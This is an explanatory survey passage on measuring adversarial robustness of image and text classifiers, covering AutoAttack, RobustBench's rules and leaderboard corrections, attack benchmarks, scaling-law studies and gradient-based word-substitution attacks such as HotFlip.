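| Defense | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
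| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Neural level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other on the PGD-trained network. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack did best.

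### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, but its developers had used a test that took far more computation, PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts.

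The targeted DLR attack alone found a lower robust accuracy than reported on 45 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was also the most dependable, as it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one network.

For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the classifier label them correctly. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

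These corrections changed the defenses' ranking as well as their scores. Adversarial interpolation had the highest reported accuracy of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, but under AutoAttack its accuracy fell below that of Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, which was by then three years old. The network with the second-highest reported accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of one MNIST network by at most 0.64 percentage points. The network's training method allows certificates of robustness, which guarantee an accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Few networks allow such a check, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

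### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To keep out defenses that only make the attacks fail, Croce and colleagues admit a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the pixels are generally not zero. This excludes defenses that round the input.
- It always gives the same output for the same image, which excludes randomized defenses.
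- It does not run an optimization loop while classifying, as some defenses that clean up the image do. Backpropagating through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

The rules make the scores more reliable but exclude some defenses. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can help make a classifier robust, and that their rules may bias the leaderboard. They intend to relax a rule once there is a reliable standard test for the defenses it excludes.

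Researchers who submit a model must have published a paper about it and must share its weights with the organizers, who rerun the evaluation. The organizers may temporarily list a model without weights if its developers have run AutoAttack, but they mark it as unverified. CIFAR-100 models are tested with the same ℓ∞ budget as CIFAR-10 models.

If Square Attack, the only black-box attack of the four, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, AutoAttack also prints a warning that its result may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues based this rule on the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. When they then ran Square Attack 30 times on each image instead of once, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

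Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation. Models are ranked by this second figure.

### The leading models

In April 2026, RobustBench had 99 entries in its main CIFAR-10 ranking and 38 in its CIFAR-100 ranking. The ImageNet row below comes from the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain, which leaves out a few leaderboard entries.

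| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Some higher ImageNet results are not on this list. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that a very large vision transformer trained on web-scale image data substantially surpassed the earlier ImageNet records under AutoAttack.

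Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. In late 2020, the top model on RobustBench had 65.87% robust accuracy, about eight points below the present leader. That leader's accuracy still drops by 20 points when images are changed in ways that hardly anyone would notice.

MeanSparse is an operator that researchers add to a network after adversarial training to reduce small variations in the network's internal signals. Networks with MeanSparse would have ranked first on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards if evaluators had used only AutoAttack. Adding the operator to the leading CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, when evaluators ran APGD with BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate operation with a smooth one on the backward pass. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from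 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network. The apparent gains came from making the attack's gradients less useful.

Another CIFAR-10 entry extends an existing robust network with a component that behaves like a stable physical system. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial examples made on the original network. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so this component did not help either.

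Such large corrections are rare. Only four of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries have a best-known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack result. The ranking lists no stronger evaluation for most of the others, so a better attack might still lower their figures. Most of the corrections are to networks with unusual components. For an ordinary network with PGD-style training, AutoAttack's figure is probably close to what a much longer search would find.

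### Scoring the attacks

AutoAttack's four parts date from 2020 or earlier, and researchers have proposed many attacks since. Cinà and colleagues limited every attack in AttackBench to 2,000 passes per image by wrapping the model in a counter that stops the attack at the limit. Their software keeps the best adversarial example found at any point, whereas many attack programs return only the last one.

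They scored the attacks by means of robustness curves. Such a curve shows a model's accuracy under attack at every perturbation budget. It starts at the clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. Cinà and colleagues also drew a reference curve for each model, using the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found for each image. The score, called optimality, compares the areas under the two curves:

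optimality = (A·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (A·ε₀ − area for the reference)

where A is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Suppose A is 90% and ε₀ is 10 gray levels, so A·ε₀ is 9. If the area is 3.6 for the attack and 3 for the reference, the optimality is 5.4/6, or 90%. The areas have a simple meaning. If the attack succeeds on every image before ε₀, the area is the average size of its perturbations, with images the model already gets wrong counting as zero. Here the attack needed 3.6 gray levels on average where 3 would have been enough.

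In ℓ∞, versions of APGD scored highest on both CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%). The best CIFAR-10 scores in ℓ1 and ℓ2 were only about 93%, so a single attack misses more in those norms.

Scores on ImageNet also depended heavily on the implementation. The version of APGD in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97% in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The choice of loss may not explain the whole gap, because Croce and Hein found that it had a much smaller effect on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, whose accuracy was 31.0% under APGD with cross-entropy and 27.7% with the targeted DLR loss.

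Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack waste part of their computational budget by computing the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracting them. This takes two backward passes, while subtracting the logits first takes one. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, including one that makes a library's DeepFool crash in some cases when it processes images in batches. Reproducing a robustness figure therefore requires knowing the library, the loss and the number of restarts as well as the name of the attack.

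### Why rankings change with the budget

Leaderboards reduce each robustness curve to a single point, and two models can change places at another point. Take two models and four images, and suppose that these are the smallest changes, in gray levels, that cause an error:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust at ε = 8 | Robust at ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 75% | 0% |
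| Model B | 4 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 50% | 50% |

Model A has higher robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8 because three of its images need perturbations slightly larger than 8 to be misclassified. Fewer of Model B's images withstand attack at that budget, but those that do would need much larger perturbations.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared 30 defenses, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and found that some rankings reversed as the perturbation budget grew. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more accurate. On ImageNet, a model with 54.1% accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget led another with 45.3%, but their order also reversed at larger budgets.

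When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses shifted at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. Some of these shifts matter little, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy. But a lead of a point or two at one budget is weak evidence that a model is more robust in general.

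Scionis and colleagues therefore propose ranking defenses by the area under the whole curve. They construct an imaginary best defense by taking, for each image, the largest perturbation that any of the models withstood. A model's Defense Optimality Index is its area divided by the area for this imaginary defense. In the CIFAR-10 example, the index is 60.4% for the model trained on three norms and 59.5% for the other, although the two models were more than 11 points apart at the standard budget.

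The index removes the need to choose a budget by weighting every budget equally, up to the point where even the imaginary defense fails. It therefore includes large budgets that are irrelevant to an operator who cares only about invisible changes. A model's score and rank also still depend on the norm. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, with an index of 87.7%, was in the lower half in each of the other three norms. A model trained against ℓ1 perturbations scored 81.9% in ℓ1 but 43.3% in ℓ∞.

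### Can a newer suite replace AutoAttack?

Scionis and colleagues needed attacks that look for the smallest perturbation to draw whole curves, because one such run shows, for every budget, whether an image survives. They collected seven, including a new minimum-norm version of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. They then built a set of attacks for each norm, starting with none and repeatedly adding the runs or iterations that raised average optimality most per query (one forward or backward pass). In ℓ∞, the minimum-norm APGD received 7,500 of the 12,000 queries.

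Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the 30 models in the procedure and tested the resulting sets on the other 13. The table compares these sets with AutoAttack at 12,000 queries per image.

| Norm | Average optimality, AutoAttack | Average optimality, new sets | Models on which the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality | Average accuracy left by the new sets at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
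| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new set of attacks is meaningfully stronger than AutoAttack in ℓ2, where it reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, where most of the competition on RobustBench takes place, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard budget. AutoAttack also used at most about 6,700 queries per image on average, because it runs later attacks only on images for which the earlier ones failed.

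The comparison of whole curves somewhat favors the new sets. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. The reference curve also came from the same collection of attacks as the new sets. A more serious limitation is that all seven attacks use gradients. The collection has no gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square Attack, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fairly test defenses that obscure their gradients. An evaluator who replaced AutoAttack with this collection would lose the check that exposed k-Winners-Take-All.

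Minimum-norm attacks reduce the computation needed to reject a weak model, because more queries can only lower its robustness curve. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defense's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop testing the new defense.

### Fixed tests and tailored tests

A fixed suite gives every model the same test, takes little expert time, and leaves the evaluator no settings to choose badly. But developers know the test in advance. One who keeps adjusting a defense until its accuracy under AutoAttack rises may unintentionally produce a defense that only resists AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem, but their strength depends on the evaluator's skill and patience, so a defense can look robust because no skilled evaluator has tried to break it.

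Croce and colleagues treat standardized and tailored attacks as complementary, and the evidence supports this view. AutoAttack exposed dozens of inflated robustness claims in a single study, which no team could have done as quickly with tailored attacks. But it later missed the problem with MeanSparse and greatly overstated the robustness of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense. A low score under AutoAttack is enough to show that a classifier is not robust. A high score deserves some trust if the network is of a familiar kind, but very little if it has a new component that no one has attacked directly.

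### Worst cases and typical cases

All of these tests measure the worst case, so a single adversarial example within the budget makes an image count as a failure. Probabilistic robustness is the share of permitted perturbations, drawn at random from a stated distribution, that leave the answer correct. If 1% of the perturbations around every image cause an error, a model's worst-case accuracy is 0% and its probabilistic robustness is 99%. PRBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares training methods using this kind of measure.

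The failure rate under random perturbations is much easier to estimate than worst-case robustness. If an evaluator tries 10,000 random perturbations of an image and none causes an error, the true failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on gradients, so it holds for any model, including one whose gradients are masked. No attack can give a comparable guarantee about the worst case.

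The appropriate measure depends on where the perturbations come from. Sensor noise isn't aimed at a classifier's weak points, so rare failures stay rare, but an attacker searches for those points. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial version of every training image for one MNIST network, yet that network would have scored perfectly on a probabilistic test with moderate random noise.

Robustness to adversarial attacks can conflict with robustness to common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. RobustBench ranks models separately on these corruptions, using average accuracy instead of worst-case accuracy. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly in the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all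 the corruptions, but an operator worried mainly about fog would do better with the ordinary network, even though its robust accuracy is zero.

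## Comparisons across many models: what goes with robustness

Researchers can attack many classifiers under one protocol to find what the robust ones have in common. Some studies compare published models, but these differ in many ways at once, so the comparisons yield only correlations. In other studies, researchers train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. The two kinds of study often differ in their findings on how much architecture, size and data matter.

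### Networks without adversarial training

The largest early comparison covered 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, none of them trained to resist attacks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran FGSM, BIM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an ℓ1 variant of it on 1,000 images, and looked for the smallest perturbation that worked on each network. For BIM with a random target class, they fitted this line:

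average ℓ∞ change = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate on clean images)

AlexNet, from 2012, has an error rate of 43.1%, which corresponds to a change of about 0.038, or 10 gray levels. NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 models, has an error rate of 17.3% and a change of about 3 gray levels. Su and colleagues concluded that improving accuracy generally reduces robustness.

The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the formula suggests. The line was fitted to only six of the 18 networks, those that no other network beat in both accuracy and robustness. Among networks chosen this way, a more accurate one is less robust by definition. A small MobileNet outside this group was still among the easiest networks to attack, though its accuracy was nearly as low as AlexNet's (59.1% against 56.9%).

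Su and colleagues also found that networks from the same family had similar robustness despite large differences in size. But the families came from different years and teams, so they differed in more than design.

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, removed that problem by testing every distinct network in a standard collection of 6,466 small architectures, all trained the same way. The networks share an overall layout and differ only in a repeated block with six connections. Each connection can be a convolution of one of two sizes, an averaging step, a plain copy or nothing. Jung and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

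In one group of 408 networks, every block had exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no smaller ones, so all the networks had the same number of parameters. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over all the attacks, still ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the 20 best networks applied the two convolutions one after the other instead of side by side.

This is good evidence that a network's architecture matters by itself, but the averages include many very small perturbation budgets, and none of the networks were adversarially trained. The size of a network's gradients predicted its rank well under FGSM and at small budgets, but not at larger ones, especially under APGD. This fits the earlier finding that the linear explanation of adversarial examples works best for very small perturbations.

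### Adversarial training changes the ranking

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents ARES-Bench, a benchmark covering 55 ImageNet models, with and without adversarial training. Among the models without it, the original vision transformers (ViT) were the most robust to larger perturbations. Among the adversarially trained models, ViT did worse than two newer designs, Swin (a transformer that works at several scales) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers). The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images.

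| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (50, 101 and 152 layers) | 34.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| ViT (small, base) | 43.7% | 49.7% | – |
| ConvNeXt (small, base, large) | 54.3% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin (small, base, large) | 55.6% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Results about ordinary networks, including those of Su and Jung's groups, therefore do not carry over automatically to networks built to resist attacks.

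The training budget matters too. A ResNet-152 that another team trained at 16/255 scored 41.0% at 4/255, below the 46.7% of the network in the table, but it scored higher than that network at 8/255. Liu and colleagues think differences in the test budget also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. In their own results, the best models of the two kinds are about two points apart.

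Adversarial training could reduce accuracy on images that nobody had attacked. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten test sets, most of which contain unusual images such as sketches, corrupted photographs or objects seen from odd angles. Adversarial training lowered this average from 51.0% to 44.4% for the large ConvNeXt, but raised it from 35.8% to 39.1% for the base ViT, possibly because the ViT had been overfitting and the adversarial examples acted as extra training data.

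### Architecture or training recipe?

The networks in the table were not all trained the same way, so the large advantage it seems to show for modern architectures may be partly due to training. Reznik and colleagues, who reused four of the networks, report that the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and an older optimizer, while the ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin models trained for 300 epochs with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

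Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggest how much this matters. They trained the small Swin without extra techniques and then added them one by one:

| Training of the small Swin | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% |
| + random image transformations | 49.7% |
| + Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 54.9% |
| + label smoothing (less extreme target probabilities) | 55.4% |
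| + averaged weights | 55.6% |

Without these techniques, the small Swin leads ResNet-152 by two points instead of nine. Most of its apparent advantage over the older design may therefore come from the recipe. The last two steps are too small to mean much, since 0.2 points is two images out of 1,000.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) varied architecture and training together. Their main architectural change was to the stem, the first layers of the network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a list of numbers, whereas a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for two small networks of similar size. Each row adds a change to the setup in the row above.

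| Training | ConvNeXt, patch stem | ConvNeXt, conv. stem | ViT, patch stem | ViT, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + start from a network trained on clean ImageNet images | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The better recipe added 11 to 14 points for every network. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt leads ViT by 3.2 points in the first row, trails it by 2.1 in the second and leads again in the third. A study that used only one of these recipes could have found either design more robust, depending on the recipe.

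The steps also depend on each other. Training failed when Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, so the 5 points that augmentation adds in the third row are partly due to the step in the second row.

The new stem helped most against attacks that the networks were not trained against. Under the basic recipe, it barely changed ConvNeXt's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but raised it from 28.9% to 40.2% against ℓ2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% against ℓ1 attacks.

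Even the same architecture can score very differently when different groups train it. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for its adversarially trained base Swin, ten points below the figure from Liu's group. The two groups used different test images, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. EasyRobust's standard recipes also differ by type of network, with 90 epochs and light augmentation for convolutional networks and 300 epochs and heavy augmentation for transformers. Differences between its Swin and ResNet results may therefore come partly from the recipes.

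Published models are not independent data points. Reznik and colleagues took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench but had to set aside seven because they were the large ConvNeXt and Swin models from ARES, smaller versions of them, or models built on their weights. A correlation across all 24 would count one group's training choices many times.

Tuning models against the attack used to test them causes a different error. A study that correlates design choices with AutoAttack scores would make a component like MeanSparse appear to improve robustness, when it only hinders the attack. Adding more models tuned against the same attack does not correct this error, but testing a few of them with a stronger attack might.

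### Size, pretraining and data

In each family that Liu and colleagues trained, the larger networks were more robust, which agrees with the 2016 result on network capacity. The large Swin has about four times as many parameters as the small one and scored 6.7 points higher. Comparisons within a family are better evidence than comparisons between families because the training recipe varies less. Parameter count is a crude measure of capacity, though. Wide-ResNet-50 has more parameters than ResNet-152 but far fewer layers, and it scored 39.3%, more than seven points lower than ResNet-152.

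Pretraining seems to help mainly by making adversarial training easier to start. In Singh's experiments, the starting network was pretrained only on the same ImageNet images, so the gain of 4.5 to 10 points did not come from extra data. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, did not help further. Liu and colleagues similarly got 57.4% for a base Swin started from ImageNet-21K weights and 57.3% for one started from random weights, although the pretrained one learned faster. Starting a ViT from the image half of CLIP lowered its accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

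These experiments used the larger collections only before adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* set its ImageNet record with both a very large transformer and web-scale data, so the record alone does not show how much each contributed.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two statistically by comparing 36 published models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks do not use gradients or limit the size of the change to the image. They include random color shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the objects being classified.

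On average, models with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate 3.2 points lower. But models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59. Fitting both factors at once gave

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

so the benefit of ten times more data shrank to about half a point, while ten times more parameters were worth 12.5 points. The formula leaves a lot unexplained. For the largest DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, it gives a success rate of about 20%, but the measured rate was 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well as this one but no better. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the selection of the data matters more than its amount, which is plausible, though the models also differ in architecture and training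 method.

The study provides little evidence about worst-case robustness, since Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. A model can classify images well despite color shifts and overlaid patterns and still fail immediately under PGD.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

The best controlled evidence on size and data comes from CIFAR-10, where generative models can supply almost unlimited synthetic training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset. The networks all belonged to one family and had 6 to 316 million parameters, and the datasets held 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the loss under attack has the form

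L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants found by fitting. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the three terms are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. Making the network and the dataset four times larger halves the first two terms, so the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Doing this again lowers it to 0.55. Each round takes about 16 times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by half as much, and the loss never goes below 0.50.

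Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, which they measured by FID, a score of how far the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones. For E the formula is

E = E₀ · (1 + FID)ᵏ

with E₀ the value for perfect images and k another fitted constant. One of their best generators had an FID of 1.76, for which E was 0.56. For perfect images it would be 0.48. Better images therefore lower the floor itself, which no amount of additional images of the same quality can do.

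The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times more computation calls for making each about three times larger. By this rule, the previous CIFAR-10 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the old record. This result tests the formula because they chose the network's size from its predictions. A larger run then reached 73.71%, which leads the RobustBench ranking.

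The long-range projections are less reliable. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with perfect images, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The largest run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the projection extrapolates by a factor of four billion. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method. A better method would follow a different curve, so the projection is more an argument against relying on scale alone than a forecast of future results.

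### Do the altered images still show their class?

A limit below 100% could mean that the training method is inadequate or that some of the test images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered images.

The people averaged about 64% accuracy. Assuming they would also have recognized all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, or one person who felt confident, gave the correct label. By this rule, 727 images, or about 7% of the test set, no longer showed their class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the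 attack had made the image look like another animal or vehicle.

The budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave every image's true label unchanged, but it apparently fails to do so for a noticeable minority of these 32 × 32 images. Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to change the true label. Faint patterns can mislead an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one often requires changing features that people use too.

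The match between 90.5% for people and 90% for the formula may still be partly a coincidence. Three researchers are a very small sample, and they also misclassified some of the clean versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. It is also not known how common invalid images are on ImageNet, where the usual budget is half as large and the pictures are much sharper.

Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the record from 73.7% to 79.5%. The corrected figure is probably too high, because AutoAttack supplies only one altered version of each image. Another version within the same limit on changes might have fooled the network while a person could still recognize it.

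### Robust models do not categorize as people do

If attacks on robust networks sometimes fool people too, robust networks might process images much as people do. To test this, Reznik and colleagues took two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at a time and searched for image-generator inputs that produced pictures the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 pictures using four classifiers and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

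Reznik and colleagues tested each classifier on the pictures designed for it and found that it agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people had labeled the same way.

The figure of about 50% is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. Whenever a person agreed with one, they disagreed with the other, so the average over all four had to be 50%. A single classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none of the four did.

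A more informative test used 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy under PGD was significantly related to its agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

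The generated pictures did not have to stay within any distance of a real photograph. Adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer constant in a small region around each training image, and most of the generated pictures probably lie far outside these regions. A model's robust accuracy can therefore be real even if the model separates lions from race cars in a way no person would.

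## Experiments on text: gradients over discrete words

A pixel can change by one gray level, but no change to a word is that small. To process text, a network looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, as it does for pixels, but the attacker can submit only words, not edited embeddings.

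Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and "good" is at (1, 2), "fine" at (1, 3), "decent" at (2, 3) and "solid" at (3, 2). If both entries of the gradient are positive, FGSM with a step of 0.4 moves "good" to (1.4, 2.4). No word is at that point, and rounding to the nearest one gives "good" again, which undoes the attack. A larger step reaches other words, but they may not fit the sentence.

In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), Xu, Zhong and colleagues tried this kind of rounding on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. A sign-based gradient attack lowered one network's accuracy only from 96.8% to 88.7%, yet the altered reviews scored 15 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. Xu and colleagues compared such texts to word salad. Rounding DeepFool's steps in the same way also produced incoherent sentences.

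Replacing a word also changes its whole embedding at once, so FGSM's linear estimate can be far off even for a close synonym.

No norm measures whether a text has kept its meaning. The ℓ0 norm can count changed words, but inserting "not" changes only one word and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word. A better search can reduce the optimization problems caused by discrete words and poor linear estimates, but an attack still needs a definition of which changes preserve meaning. For example, a search can change a sentiment classifier's answer by replacing "good" with "bad", but the new answer will be correct.

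### Perturbing embeddings during training

One way around these problems is to perturb the embeddings and never turn the result back into words. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did this during training in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. For each text, they took a gradient step of fixed ℓ2 length on all the embeddings together, then trained the network to classify the result correctly. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the network could otherwise have made them so large that the perturbation no longer mattered.

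The second method, virtual adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities and trains the network to keep those probabilities stable. The method needs no labels, so the network could also learn from 50,000 unlabeled movie reviews. The table shows error rates on unaltered test reviews from IMDB, a film website.

| Perturbation during training | Reviews used for it | Error rate |
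|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.39% |
| Random | labeled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | labeled | 6.21% |
| Random | labeled and unlabeled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | labeled and unlabeled | 5.91% |

Adversarial perturbations helped more than random ones in both comparisons. They also changed the embeddings. In the ordinary network, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", probably because the two words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth-nearest. But virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate on short excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 17.9% to 19.1%.

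Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as regularization, to help a classifier generalize to new texts. They did not propose it as a defense, because the perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any words and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

### Scoring substitutions with the gradient

To produce a readable attack, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among real substitutions. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the old token's embedding, the estimated rise in the loss from a substitution is

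(e_new − e_old) · g

where e_old and e_new are the two embeddings, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass supply the gradients for every position, so the attacker can score every possible substitution without running the network again. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing every single-character substitution directly would take 13,800 forward passes.

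The scores can still pick the wrong word. Return to the four words above and suppose that the true loss is

L = 1 + 2a + b − a²

where *a* and *b* are the changes in the two numbers of the embedding of "good". At "good" itself, the gradient is (2, 1).

| Replacement for "good" | Change in embedding | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| decent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
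| fine | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

"Solid" has the highest score but does not raise the loss, because the a² term cancels the gain. An attacker working on pixels could stop halfway, at a change of (1, 0), where the loss is 1 higher, but an attacker working on text cannot, because there is no word at that point.

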